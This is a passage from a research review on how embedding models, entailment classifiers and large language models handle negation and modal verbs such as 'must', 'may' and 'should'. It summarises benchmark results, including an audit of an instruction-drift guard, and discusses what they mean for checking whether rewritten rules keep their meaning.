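The constant a controls how strongly the weights favour dimensions that respond to negation. When a = 0, all dimensions have equal weight. The weighting does not change the model.

On held-out STS sentences, the weights raised the universal models' average accuracy in picking the paraphrase over the negation from 77.25 to 81.93 percent. Their correlation with human ratings fell by about one point. Gains were larger on SemAntoNeg, where a model must pick the correct paraphrase from three candidates that contain negations and antonyms. The model has to detect that a sentence keeps its meaning when a negation is added or removed and an antonym replaces a word, as when "open" becomes "not closed". With weights learned from 200 SemAntoNeg examples, average accuracy rose from about 59 to 74 percent. The best model Cao tested, which is built on a large language model,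 improved from 82 to 87 percent.

Weights cannot add information to a vector, so the gains mean that the models' vectors already contained some information about negation, to which plain cosine similarity gave too little weight.

Research on image search also finds that similarity scores handle negation poorly, although the text vectors do contain some information about it. *Similarity Is Not Logic* (Alshehri, Yang and colleagues, 2026) studied CLIP, a model that places captions and images in one vector space. For "no X", images without the object should score above images with it, but CLIP ranked such pairs correctly only about 12 percent of the time. Adding "not" moved the text vectors of different objects in similar directions (average cosine 0.62), and using that movement alone ranked the images correctly 70 percent of the time. Amplifying the part of the vector that the object's name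 does not account for raised accuracy to about 66 percent. For "neither A nor B", this part pointed the wrong way, and amplifying it did not help. Fine-tuning on negated captions left every model below chance, the best at 19 percent. *Know-Thy-Not* (2026) likewise argues that correcting a single text vector only dilutes the negated concept. Both papers compare text with images, so their numbers do not apply to pairs of rules.

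The cosine itself may also be a poor measure. Nastase and Merlo (2025), in *Testing the assumptions about the geometry of sentence embedding spaces*, computed several vectors for the same sentence with each of four older models. In Electra, two of these vectors were almost perpendicular but worked about equally well on linguistic tasks. In RoBERTa, two vectors with a high cosine performed very differently. They conclude that linguistic information lies in weighted combinations of dimensions, which the cosine does not reflect. They did not test negation in rewordings, but their results fit with the success of Cao's weights.

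### Repairs and their costs

A more direct fix is to retrain the model on negated sentences. In *This is not correct! Negation-aware Evaluation of Language Generation Systems*, Anschütz, Lozano and Groh (2023) assembled CANNOT, a dataset of 68,780 sentence pairs, half negated and half paraphrased. Most of the negated pairs come from a collection of claims and refutations based on Wikipedia, and the researchers produced others with a negation program that Cao later reused. They added human-rated translations so that the models would still detect other errors, then trained two models on the mixture. NegMPNet is a retrained version of the embedding model all-mpnet-base-v2, and NegBLEURT is a version of BLEURT, a metric that predicts a quality score directly from two texts.

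NegMPNet and NegBLEURT both improved sharply on DEMETR, a set of translations with deliberate errors. A higher sensitivity means that the error lowers the score more. NegMPNet's sensitivity to negation was 0.65, compared with 0.14 for the original model, and its sensitivity to antonyms rose from 0.07 to 0.24. NegBLEURT's sensitivity to negation was 0.93, compared with 0.15 for BLEURT-20, an established version of BLEURT.

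This made NegMPNet worse at some other tasks. On MTEB, a broad benchmark for embeddings, its retrieval score fell from 43.10 to 36.12 and its clustering score from 43.69 to 38.45, although classification improved. Lower retrieval scores hardly matter to someone who uses the model only to check paraphrases. NegBLEURT's low sensitivity to shuffled words (0.05, against 0.46 for BLEURT-20) is more relevant for that use. Part of that gap may come from NegBLEURT's very small base model.

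Truong and colleagues tested NegMPNet on kinds of negation that are mostly missing from CANNOT. In NevIR, a model has to match two contrasting queries to the right documents, and guessing succeeds 25 percent of the time. The original model scored 8 percent and NegMPNet 18 percent. On queries that exclude something, guessing succeeds 50 percent of the time. The original model scored 69 percent on these, and NegMPNet 47 percent. Truong and colleagues' own model, HedgeMPNet, scored 41 percent on NevIR and 73 percent on the exclusion queries, but its retrieval performance fell by a similar amount to NegMPNet's.

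HedgeMPNet was trained on 31,000 sentences, each with four negations and two hedged versions, such as "I will probably go to school" for "I will go to school". Training pushed the negations away from the original sentence and pulled the hedged versions closer to it. Treating hedged versions as similar is reasonable for statements of fact, but the list of hedging words includes "may", "should" and "must". A model that learns to ignore an added "may" could become worse at detecting when a duty turns into a permission. This remains a conjecture because the benchmarks that Truong and colleagues used do not test obligations.

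### Tests that change the modal verb

Few studies of embeddings vary modal verbs as well as negation. *Modal Sense Disambiguation in Language Models* (2026) uses cosine similarity in seven language models to distinguish the epistemic senses of "may" and "must" from their other senses, but not to detect when one verb replaces the other. Apart from Baral's work on statutes, covered in a later section, the main evidence comes from Frias, who audited a "drift guard" in a working system. The guard compares a rewritten instruction with the original and raises an alarm if their cosine similarity falls below 0.60.

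Frias gave the guard 56 rewritten instructions with altered meanings, and it flagged none of them. The lowest cosine similarity among them was 0.832. One edit changed "Withhold the study drug" to "Administer the study drug" for participants with chest tightness, and the edited instruction scored 0.96. The guard also passed all 15 faithful rewordings, which scored between 0.869 and 0.993. No cut-off could have separated the two groups well, as the AUROC for each kind of edit shows.

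| Edit | First set | Separately written set |
|---|---|---|
| "must" to "should" | 0.000 | 0.125 |
| Changed quantity or unit | 0.160 | 0.067 |
| Negation | 0.433 | 0.442 |
| Constraint deleted | 0.480 | 0.467 |

An AUROC of 0.000 means that every instruction weakened from "must" to "should" scored above every faithful rewording. Word overlap probably accounts for much of this, since the edit replaces only one common word. The first set has only five faithful rewordings and the second has ten. The figures also come from one embedding model, which performed at about chance on the pairs with matched overlap.

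Better components did not solve the problem. When Frias replaced the guard's model with one of the two that had done best on the matched pairs, accuracy stayed at about chance. A rule that accounted for word overlap scored 0.75 on the material used to develop it but 0.53 on the separately written set. Replacing the cosine with an NLI model gave an AUROC of 0.83 on the development material but also only 0.53 on the separate set.

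## Do entailment models understand negation?

The NLI model that Frias tried failed on new material, as models that have learned a shortcut typically do. Researchers have known since 2018 that the main NLI datasets contain a shortcut for negation. Most experiments on small NLI models date from 2018 to 2022, which is old for this field, but they remain relevant because developers still compute entailment scores with such models, trained on the same datasets.

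### A shortcut in the training data

The workers who wrote hypotheses for SNLI and MNLI had to invent a contradiction for every premise, and adding a negation is often the quickest way. *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2018) gives an example in which the premise describes a woman selling bamboo sticks and the contradiction reads "A woman is not taking money for any of her sticks." Across the datasets, words such as "nobody", "no", "never" and "nothing" became strong signs of contradiction. The labels on these pairs are correct, but a model can often predict them from the hypothesis alone.

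To measure how often the hypothesis alone is enough to predict the label, Gururangan and colleagues trained a simple classifier without the premises. It chose the right label for 67 percent of SNLI's test pairs and about 53 percent of MNLI's, while always choosing the most common label would have scored about 35 percent. Besides negation, its clues included purpose clauses, which pointed to neutral, and general words such as "animal", which pointed to entailment. The best full NLI model in the study scored 93.4 percent on the SNLI pairs that the simple classifier got right and 72.7 percent on the others.

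Negation is unevenly distributed across the labels in SNLI and MNLI. *Analyzing machine-learned representations* (2019) found that 58.4 percent of SNLI pairs with a negation are contradictions, compared with 33.3 percent expected by chance. In one MNLI training split of 206,175 pairs, *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (2020) counted only 1,521 entailments that contain "nobody", "no", "never" or "nothing". A model trained on that split therefore has very few examples to learn from in which a sentence with "never" follows from another sentence, as happens when someone faithfully rewords a prohibition.

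*Analyzing machine-learned representations* reports that InferSent, an early model trained on SNLI, tended to label a pair as a contradiction if only one of its sentences contained a negation. A paraphrase check that used this shortcut on the file-deletion rule would catch the version that drops "not", though for the wrong reason. It would reject "is forbidden to delete", which is faithful but has no negation word, and it would miss the error in "is not required to delete" because the "not" is still there. A test set that contained only dropped negations would not reveal either of these failures.

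### Adding "not" to the test pairs

The problem doesn't show up in the collections' own test sets, because workers wrote them the same way as the training pairs. Hossain, Kovatchev and colleagues (2020) found in *An Analysis of Natural Language Inference Benchmarks through the Lens of Negation* that existing benchmarks contain few negations, and that a model could often ignore them and still choose the right label. They therefore built pairs in which negation matters, starting with 500 random pairs each from SNLI, MNLI and RTE (an older, smaller collection with only the labels "entailment" and "not entailment"). From each pair they made three new ones by adding "not" to the main verb of the premise, of the hypothesis, or of both, and then labelled all 4,500 new pairs by hand.

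In one of the new pairs, the premise is "They watched me constantly for weeks" and the hypothesis is "They did not leave me on my own for weeks." The correct label is entailment, and removing "not" would change it to contradiction. A model that treats "not" as a sign of contradiction would wrongly label the original pair a contradiction.

The table shows the percentage accuracy of two models on the original and negated test pairs. Hosseini, Hjelm and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding by Understanding Not*, tested BERT, a small language model, after fine-tuning it (training it further) on each collection. Rezaei and Blanco (2025), in *Making Language Models Robust Against Negation*, did the same with RoBERTa-large, a later model about three times the size.

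| Model | SNLI | SNLI, negated | MNLI | MNLI, negated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 89.5 | 44.2 | 83.0 | 60.6 |
| RoBERTa-large | 93.1 | 56.0 | 90.6 | 69.9 |

RoBERTa-large scored as high on the original test pairs that happen to contain negation (93.1 percent for SNLI and 90.7 percent for MNLI) as on the test sets overall. A high score on the standard benchmarks, even on their negated sentences, is therefore poor evidence that a model can handle negation in rules.

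The drop probably overstates how badly the models misunderstand "not". The mix of labels changed, with neutral the most common label in the MNLI part of the new pairs, and some of the new labels are wrong. In one example from Hosseini and colleagues, the premise is that Marks & Spencer's directors refuse to reconsider a higher bid from Philip Green. The hypothesis that Green does not try to take over the company is labeled "entailment", although the premise includes his bid. Still, a few bad labels can hardly explain a 45-point drop.

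### Training against the shortcut

Hosseini and colleagues tried to improve BERT's handling of negation before fine-tuning it on NLI. They gave it a sentence followed by its negation with one word missing, such as "Humans have a rational soul. Humans do not have a rational ...", and penalised it for predicting the original word. The penalty is −log(1 − p), where p is the probability that the model gives to "soul", so it grows without limit as p approaches 1. The resulting model, BERTNOT, had a mean error rate of about 4 percent when completing sentences such as "iOS is not developed by ...", compared with about 9 percent for BERT.

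Little of this carried over to entailment. Accuracy on the negated SNLI pairs rose from 44.2 to 46.0 percent and on the negated MNLI pairs from 60.6 to 60.9 percent. Only RTE showed a large gain, from 65.5 to 74.5 percent. The researchers suspect that fine-tuning on the two large collections made the model forget what it had learned about negation.

Rezaei and Blanco's results fit that explanation. They trained BERT and RoBERTa to distinguish the real next sentence in a Wikipedia article from the same sentence with a negation added or removed. For example, "It didn't display any images" is a sensible continuation of "The computer screen stayed blank", but "It displayed some images" is not. This training raised the smaller BERT's accuracy on the negated RTE pairs from 52.7 to 74.5 percent. RoBERTa-large's accuracy went from 56.0 to 56.5 percent on negated SNLI and stayed at 69.9 percent on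 negated MNLI. In both studies, the models did their extra training before they learned the NLI task, including the shortcut, from SNLI or MNLI.

### Narrower and broader terms

Negation reverses entailment between narrower and broader terms, as the example of permanent deletion showed. The MoNLI dataset (Geiger, Richardson and Potts, 2020) tests this by replacing a noun in SNLI sentences with a more general or more specific one. "The man owns a dog" entails "The man owns a mammal", but negating both sentences reverses the direction. "The man does not own a mammal" entails "The man does not own a dog", but the converse fails because a man without a dog may own a cat.

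Suppose a rewording makes a prohibition stricter by changing "The agent must not reveal passwords" to "The agent must not reveal credentials". A model that recognized passwords as credentials but ignored the "not" would wrongly predict that the original entails the new rule and that the new rule does not entail the original. A forward-only check would then wrongly approve the change, but a bidirectional check would still reject it because the reverse direction would score low.

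### Negation of part of a clause

In Hossain and colleagues' sentences, "not" always attaches to the main verb and usually negates the whole clause. *Not another Negation Benchmark* (Truong, Cohn and colleagues, 2022) tests sentences in which "not" negates only part of the clause. Its test suite, NaN-NLI, has 258 sentence pairs built from 48 premises, most of which are examples from a reference grammar of English. One premise is "I found his story not wholly convincing", where "not" applies to "wholly". This premise entails "I did not find his story wholly convincing" and contradicts "I found his story wholly not convincing". A RoBERTa model labelled both hypotheses as entailments.

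Each hypothesis is worded so much like its premise that similarity doesn't distinguish entailments from contradictions. The average BERTScore was 0.96 for both. Truong and colleagues scored the models by F1, which combines precision and recall and is 1 for a perfect model. RoBERTa fine-tuned on MNLI reached 0.86 on MNLI pairs that already contained negation, 0.68 on the MNLI pairs of Hossain and colleagues, and 0.58 on NaN-NLI. It labelled every hypothesis correctly for only 12 of the 48 premises in NaN-NLI. Further training on the pairs of Hossain and colleagues raised that number to 14.

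Most mistakes on NaN-NLI were pairs that the models wrongly labelled as entailments. The negation shortcut would cause the opposite error. Truong and colleagues trace these mistakes to another bias in MNLI, where shared words are a strong sign of entailment. Wrongly predicting entailment is also the more dangerous error in a paraphrase check, because it leads to false approvals.

The further-trained model's error rate depended heavily on what "not" applied to. The model was wrong on 56 percent of pairs when "not" applied to a word of quantity ("not all", "not many"), on 7 percent for prepositional phrases ("Not for the first time"), and on none for one of two coordinated phrases ("not on Friday but on Saturday").

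### Scope in duties

The part of a sentence that a negation applies to is its scope. In rules, scope can separate a prohibition from an exemption.

| Rule | What "not" applies to | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Users must not share their logs. | The sharing | Nobody may share |
| Users need not share their logs. | The duty to share | Everyone may choose |
| Not all users must share their logs. | The word "all" | At least one user may choose |

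If there is at least one user, each of these rules entails the ones below it but not the ones above. Moving the "not" in the third rule can easily produce "All users must not share their logs", which most people would read as the first rule. A faithful rewording would be "Some users need not share their logs".

NaN-NLI contains few sentences about duties, but Truong and colleagues discuss a pair with the same structure. "She didn't promise to help him" neither entails nor contradicts "She promised not to help him". Replacing "promise" with "be required" gives the same contrast as between "is not required to delete" and "is required not to delete". Given the 56 percent error rate, "not all users must" will probably also be hard for small NLI models, although that rate comes from sentences about ordinary events.

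Errors about the scope of negation harm a bidirectional check more than errors about broader and narrower terms. If a model treats "must not delete" and "is not required to delete" as two ways of negating "delete", it will report entailment in both directions, and the check will accept replacing the first with the second, even though that removes the prohibition.

### Large language models up to 2023

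The experiments so far concern small models fine-tuned to label pairs. A paraphrase check would use LLMs as judges, and the evidence on those starts with models that are now old. *Language models are not naysayers* (Truong, Baldwin and colleagues, 2023) tested models from 125 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) up to GPT-3's 175 billion. When completing sentences such as "Ibuprofen isn't a kind of ...", larger models were more likely than smaller ones to supply a word that would be right without the negation. The paper links this to larger models' greater tendency to memorise their training data.

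GPT-3 labeled 27 percent of the negated SNLI pairs correctly, less than the 33 percent expected from guessing. InstructGPT, a version trained to follow instructions, scored 64 percent, and 67 percent when the prompt stated that the question required reasoning about negation. That was higher than RoBERTa-large's score after fine-tuning. On the negated MNLI pairs, InstructGPT's best score was 63 percent, somewhat below RoBERTa-large's.

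Instruction training did not help with MoNLI. InstructGPT scored 47 percent, below the 50 percent expected from guessing, and a hint about negation lowered its score to 40 percent. Truong and colleagues suspect that the model had learned how broader and narrower terms relate and applied that relation to negated sentences without reversing it. They also warn that their findings may not hold for newer models, since ChatGPT did well on difficult examples in a small trial.

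### Do current models still overlook "not"?

Entailment models understand negation in some tasks. In *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026) separately asked eight models paired questions such as "What is the capital of Spain?" and "What is not the capital of Spain?" When a model answered the first question correctly, they counted how often it repeated that answer to the second. Claude Sonnet 5 did so in 40 percent of these cases, GPT-5.6 Luna in 52 percent, and Llama 3.1 8B, the worst of the open models, in 71 percent.

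The open models repeated the original answer more often when they were more confident of it. Yoon and colleagues examined activity inside the models, mainly Gemma 3 12B, and found that negation weakens the components that retrieve "Madrid" while other components promote a default answer such as "Paris". Sometimes the weakening is too slight, and the model repeats the original answer. In one component, the share of attention on the words that point to the original answer fell from 36 to 9 percent when the model changed its answer, but only from 38 to 17 percent when it repeated the original. The model also tends to fail when its default answer is the same as the original.

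One training method requires a stronger correction when the model is more confident. It raised the rate of changed answers from 58 to 97 percent on the kind of question used in training, and from 47 to 85 percent on five other kinds. Almost all the new answers were still of the right type, such as a city for a question about capitals.

Questions like "What is not the capital of Spain?" are odd, and a model might reasonably take the "not" for a slip. The task also differs from a paraphrase check, where the model sees both versions at once and doesn't have to produce an alternative. The closest equivalent might be a rule that goes against what a model expects, such as "The agent must not ask for confirmation before deleting files". If strong expectations can outweigh a "not" in a question, they might also do so in a rule, but this experiment did not test rules.

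### Agreeing with "should" and "should not"

*Framing Instability in LLM Ethical Stance* (Elkins and Chun, 2026), an audit of moral judgements, comes closer to the language of duty. Elkins and Chun wrote 14 dilemmas in seven fields, such as medicine, finance and the military. In one, a repairman who can't afford surgery for his daughter has the chance to rob a store. Sixteen models had to agree or disagree with a proposal about each dilemma, which came in four forms. Each model answered each form 30 times, for a total of 26,880 responses.

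Elkins and Chun counted both agreement with a positive proposal and disagreement with a negative one as endorsement of the action. The table gives results in percent. The small open-weight models have one to four billion parameters, which anyone can download.

| Proposal | Small open-weight models | US commercial models | Chinese models |
|---|---|---|---|
| He should rob the store | 24 | 25 | 37 |
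| He should not rob the store | 77 | 34 | 21 |
| He should save his daughter even if it means he must rob the store | 31 | 32 | 39 |
| He should not save his daughter if it means he must rob the store | 100 | 57 | 44 |

The proposals in the table come from the robbery dilemma, but the percentages cover all 14 dilemmas. Small models disagreed with "should" 76 percent of the time and with "should not" 77 percent of the time, so the "not" made almost no difference. Read literally, the first column means that they endorse an action three times as often when the proposal forbids it, because disagreeing with "should not" counts as endorsement. Since the instructions did not define agreement, a model that disapproved of robbery may have answered "disagree" to both.

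Human coders' judgments supported that reading. The coders examined 198 of the responses, including the models' written reasons. The original method had counted 102 of these as endorsements. The coders rejected 39 of the 102, or 38 percent, and in 25 of those 39 the response opposed the action. In the whole sample, 13 percent of responses gave reasons that contradicted their verdict. The share was 32 percent for the small open-weight models and below 5 percent for the other two groups. The models had to give their verdict before their reasons, which probably made such contradictions more common.

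A model could also reject both proposals without contradicting itself if it thought the action was permissible but not required, because "should" and "should not" can both be false. The coders found only one such response, so such cases explain very little of the pattern.

The models in this audit judged proposals and were not given a prohibition to follow, so the figures of 77 and 100 percent do not measure how often models do what a rule forbids. Elkins and Chun state that whether the same instability affects compliance with instructions is a hypothesis they did not test. For a paraphrase check, the main lesson is that an LLM judge's verdict may depend on whether the prompt asks if the meaning is the same or if it has changed. Asking both ways would expose some of the unstable verdicts. Letting the model reason might also help. The reasoning version of Grok 4.1 varied by an average of 20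 percentage points across the four forms, compared with 47 for the version without reasoning.

### Which "not" does a rule mean?

Some rules don't specify what counts as "not". The file-deletion rule applies unless the user has confirmed, but an agent's records may contain no confirmation. On one reading, anything the agent cannot establish is false, so the user has not confirmed. On another, it is undetermined whether the user has confirmed.

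Logic programming has precise versions of such readings, and *Not What You Meant* (Bao, Mensfelt and colleagues, 2026) tested whether LLMs can follow whichever one the prompt specifies. The readings give different answers when rules refer to each other in a circle. Take the two rules "Ann is on duty if Bob is not" and "Bob is on duty if Ann is not". They are consistent with either Ann alone or Bob alone being on duty. A credulous reading accepts a conclusion that holds in at least one of these cases, so it accepts that Ann is on duty. A sceptical reading requires the conclusion to hold in both, so it does not. The "well-founded" reading leaves it undefined whether Ann is on duty. The fourth reading uses a procedure that tries to prove each statement and treats it as false if the proof fails, and here the procedure loops forever.

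Bao and colleagues generated 120 sets of rules, used logic software to find the correct answer under each reading, and gave six models the rules in plain language. Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol answered every question correctly when the prompt named the reading. An older model, o4-mini, scored between 98 and 100 percent on three readings and 81 percent on the well-founded one, where it tended to answer "false" when the correct answer was "undefined". Three open models with 8 to 32 billion parameters scored between 31 and 74 percent, depending on the model and the reading.

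Claude Sonnet 5 made no mistakes on the rule puzzles, but it repeated the original answer to 40 percent of the negated questions in the study by Yoon and colleagues. Its failures with "not" therefore can't come from a general inability to reason about negation. One difference is that the rule puzzles contain everything needed to solve them, whereas a question about Spain prompts the model to recall a fact.

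When the prompt did not specify a reading, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol gave the same answer as each other on each of the 120 sets of rules. They gave a definite answer only if at least one consistent solution existed and all such solutions agreed, which matches none of the four readings. A developer who wants missing information to count as "no" should say so in the judge's prompt.

The open models also changed their answer in 54 to 67 percent of cases when Bao and colleagues shuffled the rules, even though the order doesn't affect the correct answers. They did much better when they only had to translate the rules into a formal program and logic software did the reasoning. On a separate set of 44 problems under the well-founded reading, this raised the best open model's accuracy from 59 to 95 percent.

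## Can models tell an obligation from a permission?

Negation determines whether a rule requires or forbids an action, and the modal verb determines how binding the rule is. Entailment models were trained on many negated sentences, though they partly learned a shortcut from them. Their training included far fewer examples of "must", "should" and "may", and the usual tests rarely covered these words.

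### Modal verbs in the standard datasets

*GLUE* (2018), a widely used collection of language tasks, includes a set of sentence pairs for diagnosing model errors. The set's four broad categories are lexical semantics, predicate-argument structure (who did what to whom), logic and knowledge. The *Survey of NLU Benchmarks Diagnosing Linguistic Phenomena* (2025) counts the items in this set and four others under 18 headings, such as quantifiers, ellipsis and comparatives, but none of the headings is modality. *GLUE* divides its categories further, so some pairs may still depend on a modal verb, but scores for the broad categories would not show how a model handles those pairs.

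MNLI has the same gap. In *Are Natural Language Inference Models IMPPRESsive?*, Jeretič, Warstadt and colleagues (2020) searched MNLI for scalar implicatures, the suggestions that speakers make by choosing the weaker of two words, as when "may" suggests "need not". Three experts checked 200 random sentence pairs. At least two of them agreed on only three implicatures, all of which depended on general knowledge rather than on a pair of words such as "can" and "have to".

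The researchers then generated their own test set, IMPPRES, from templates. One part has 100 groups of 12 pairs about "can" and "have to". In half of the pairs, the two sentences contradict each other on any reading, as "has to" and "does not have to" do. BERT, fine-tuned on MNLI, got nearly all of these right. For the other pairs, the correct label depends on how the two verbs relate. Logically, "has to" entails "can", but "can" neither entails nor contradicts "has to". A reader who takes "can" to suggest "doesn't have to" would call both pairs contradictions.

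Either standard would have been reasonable, but BERT followed neither on the modal pairs. Its answers were spread over all three labels without any pattern, and Jeretič and colleagues concluded that it did not know well enough what the modal words meant. By contrast, only 9 percent of its answers on "some" and "all" fitted neither standard.

BERT dates from 2018. These pairs are also an imperfect test of obligation and permission, because "can" often expresses ability. BERT's labels did reflect that a modal weakens a statement of fact. Given a premise such as "It's possible that Jo's cat yawned", it usually labelled the plain statement that the cat yawned as neutral.

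### Why ignoring modality once helped

For some purposes, overlooking modal words improves results. Guillou, Bijl de Vroe and colleagues (2021) found this in *Blindness to Modality Helps Entailment Graph Mining*, which deals with entailment graphs, networks in which a link from "buy" to "own" means that whoever buys something owns it. A program learns the links by counting which names occur with which phrases in the news. People described as being president are also described as having run for president, but many people run and lose, so the program links "be president" to "run for president" and not the reverse. Sentences such as "Clinton might be president" ought to distort the counts if the program ignores "might", because Hillary Clinton ran and never became president.

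To find out, the researchers extracted about 41 million statements from news articles. About 15 percent of these were modal, conditional, counterfactual or attributed to someone. The researchers built one graph from all the statements, after removing the modal words. They built a second from only the statements the articles asserted as fact, and a third from a random sample the same size as the asserted set. Higher scores in the table are better.

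| Statements used | General pairs | Pairs that hold in one direction only | Sports pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.190 | 0.163 | 0.453 |
| Random 85 percent | 0.184 | 0.157 | 0.422 |
| Asserted only | 0.171 | 0.136 | 0.468 |

On the general pairs, the random sample beat the asserted statements, so the amount of data cannot explain the difference. Guillou and colleagues suggest that the mixed data cover a wider range of phrases, and that journalists mostly mention possibilities that are already likely. For example, in February 2013 one report said that Michael Dell and an investment firm would buy the company Dell, and a report the next day said they had. Sport is different because journalists speculate about both possible results of a match. A program that ignores "might" could then learn that winning entails losing.

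This method removes modal words, but a paraphrase check for rules needs them. Without them, "The agent may delete files" and "The agent must delete files" become the same statement. Good performance on general entailment is therefore not evidence that a model distinguishes the two.

### Testing the deontic square

*Normative Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Ozeki, Ando and colleagues, 2025) uses the deontic square to test five models from 2024: GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.3 70B, Llama 3.1 8B and Phi-4. The test has 11 patterns of inference about duties, eight of which are matched with patterns about knowledge. For instance, the inference from "this is obligatory" to "this is permitted" is matched with the inference from "this is established" to "there is a chance of this".

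Most patterns had 60 items. A third of these agreed with common sense, a third contradicted it ("It is not obligatory to care for your children"), and a third used invented words such as "flibbertigibbet". The models had to answer "entailment" or "non-entailment". The table shows GPT-4o's accuracy in percent on the eight matched patterns when the prompt contained only the instruction and the problem. The examples are shortened.

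| Inference | Example | Valid? | Duties | Knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not required, so permitted not to | Showering daily is not mandatory, so not doing so is acceptable | Yes | 97 | 100 |
| Permitted not to, so not required | Missing the party is permissible, so there is no duty to go | Yes | 100 | 97 |
| Not permitted, so required not to | Littering is not permitted, so not littering is mandatory | Yes | 72 | 87 |
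| Not permitted, so not required | Lying in court is unacceptable, so nobody has to do it | Yes | 100 | 75 |
| Required, so permitted | You must look after your health, so you can choose to | Yes | 57 | 92 |
| Not required, so not permitted | Using the internet is not required, so it is not allowed | No | 100 | 100 |
| Permitted not to, so required not to | You are allowed not to drive, so you must not | No | 100 | 100 |
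| Permitted, so required | Helping others is permissible, so it is required | No | 100 | 100 |

GPT-4o never mistook a permission for an obligation, or "not required" for "not allowed". A bidirectional check based on it should therefore reject "is not required to delete" as a paraphrase of "must not delete". A forward-only check would approve the change, because GPT-4o always correctly inferred "not required" from "not permitted".

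Some of the other models would be less safe. Llama 3.1 8B accepted the inference from "not required" to "not allowed" 45 percent of the time. When told that someone is allowed not to do something, Llama 3.3 70B inferred 30 percent of the time that they must not do it, and Phi-4 did so 33 percent of the time.

GPT-4o's score of 72 on prohibitions reflects a different problem, because here it rejected valid rewordings. "Not permitted" and "required not to" are equivalent in the deontic square, so a paraphrase check should accept either as a rewording of the other. GPT-4o accepted the equivalence for all the prohibitions that agreed with common sense but for only 45 percent of those that contradicted it. When the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning, its accuracy across both groups fell to 32 percent. Perhaps it treated "not permitted" as meaning only that nobody had given permission, which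 is weaker than a duty to refrain. A check with this weakness would reject many faithful rewordings of prohibitions, particularly when the prohibition looks odd out of context.

Common sense affected the other patterns too. Across all the patterns about duties, GPT-4o scored 94 percent on items that agreed with common sense and 72 percent on items that contradicted it. One of the harder patterns had no items that agreed with common sense, but the gap is still 17 points without that pattern.

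### "Must" and "can choose to"

The next table shows each model's accuracy (%) on all 11 patterns about duties and on the step from obligation to permission alone. "Zero-shot" is the plain prompt. The "few-shot" prompt adds one solved example of each pattern, and the "reasoning" prompt includes an instruction to think step by step.

| Model | All patterns, zero-shot | All, few-shot | All, reasoning | Obligation to permission, zero-shot | Same, few-shot | Same, reasoning |
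|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 84.2 | 97.0 | 85.3 | 57 | 82 | 78 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 81.4 | 87.2 | 80.5 | 38 | 85 | 18 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 78.8 | 94.1 | 80.8 | 82 | 80 | 80 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 70.3 | 73.3 | 73.3 | 38 | 15 | 33 |
| Phi-4 | 82.5 | 80.9 | 78.6 | 68 | 92 | 67 |

GPT-4o's 97.0 percent partly measures how well it picks up the researchers' conventions, because the solved examples reveal the expected answer for each pattern. Even with these examples, inferring a permission from an obligation was still difficult. In an example from Ozeki and colleagues, GPT-4o did not infer from "you must take care of your health" that you can choose to. Its explanation was that "must" makes this a requirement and "can choose to" makes it optional.

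In ordinary English, GPT-4o's answer is right and the label is wrong. Someone can choose to do A only if both doing it and not doing it are permitted, P(A) and P(not A), and P(not A) contradicts the obligation O(A). The researchers marked the inference as valid because they used "can choose to" as one of five phrases for a plain permission, alongside "permitted", "allowed", "permissible" and "acceptable".

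The phrase "can choose to" may account for many of the errors. If the five phrases were equally common, a model that always rejected this one and made no other mistakes would score 80 percent. Llama 3.3 70B scored close to that with all three prompts, and GPT-4o did with two of them. With the plain prompt, GPT-4o scored 57 percent, so it must have rejected some of the other phrases as well. "May" suggests that one need not do something, which probably influenced those answers.

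Ozeki and colleagues call GPT-4o inconsistent because it accepted "not permitted, so not required" but rejected the logically equivalent "required, so permitted". They are right if the words have only their literal meanings. But any meaning a word only implies tends to disappear when the word is negated. People read "You may not lie in court" as forbidding lying, not as saying that lying is either forbidden or required. So someone who reads "may" as "may but need not" can accept the first inference and reject the second without being confused about obligations.

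The labels follow standard deontic logic on the step from obligation to permission. On three patterns with "or", they instead follow ordinary readers' judgments, which conflict with that logic. Under these labels, permission to travel to Japan or France implies permission to travel to Japan, but a duty to tell the truth does not imply a duty to tell the truth or lie. Most models agreed with the label on the Japan example. In cases like the truth-telling example, GPT-4o accepted the inference 60 percent of the time with the plain prompt and never with solved examples or reasoning.

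GPT-4o's supposed error does no harm in a paraphrase check. It is useful when the check tests only whether the original entails the paraphrase, because GPT-4o then rejects some changes from "must" to "may" that a perfect model would approve. A check that tests entailment in both directions would reject those changes anyway, since GPT-4o never accepted the inference from permission to obligation.

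### Applying a rule to a case

Ozeki and colleagues also tested syllogisms, which combine a rule with a fact. GPT-4o made no mistakes when it only had to apply the rule, for example to conclude that Mia must submit assignments because she is a first-year student and all first-year students must submit them. It was less reliable when it had to conclude that Mia is not a first-year student because she does not have to submit assignments. With the plain prompt, it accepted 67 percent of these inferences when the rule began with "all" and 92 percent when the rule began with "if".

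The models did worst on an invalid inference that many people also make. If first-year students must submit assignments and Mia is not a first-year student, she is not necessarily exempt, because another rule may require her to submit them. Across all the syllogisms about duties, GPT-4o scored 78 percent with the plain prompt, 92 percent with solved examples and 86 percent with reasoning. The invalid inference matters for the file-deletion rule, which strictly does not cover files whose deletion the user has confirmed. A model that assumes those files may be deleted could accept a rewording that adds this permission to the original rule.

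### Does "must" make anything an obligation?

None of these patterns contains "should". Park, Lee and Choi (2025) included it in *Deontological Keyword Bias*, which tests how far modal words alone influence a model's judgement. They added "must", "ought to", "should" or "have to" to everyday sentences, such as "I play with the boy's cars", and to sentences about the duties of a role, such as a laboratory technician keeping samples sealed until testing. They then asked models whether each sentence was deontic.

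GPT-4o answered yes for 2 percent of the everyday sentences without a modal word and 98 percent of those with one. For the sentences about roles, the share rose from 6 to 99 percent. A hundred people rated similar sentences for obligation. Adding "must" raised their average rating for the everyday sentences from 1.9 to 3.3 out of 5, and GPT-4o's from 0.1 to 4.9. The two scales may not match exactly, since the people's ratings started at 1, but people clearly relied less on the word "must" than GPT-4o did.

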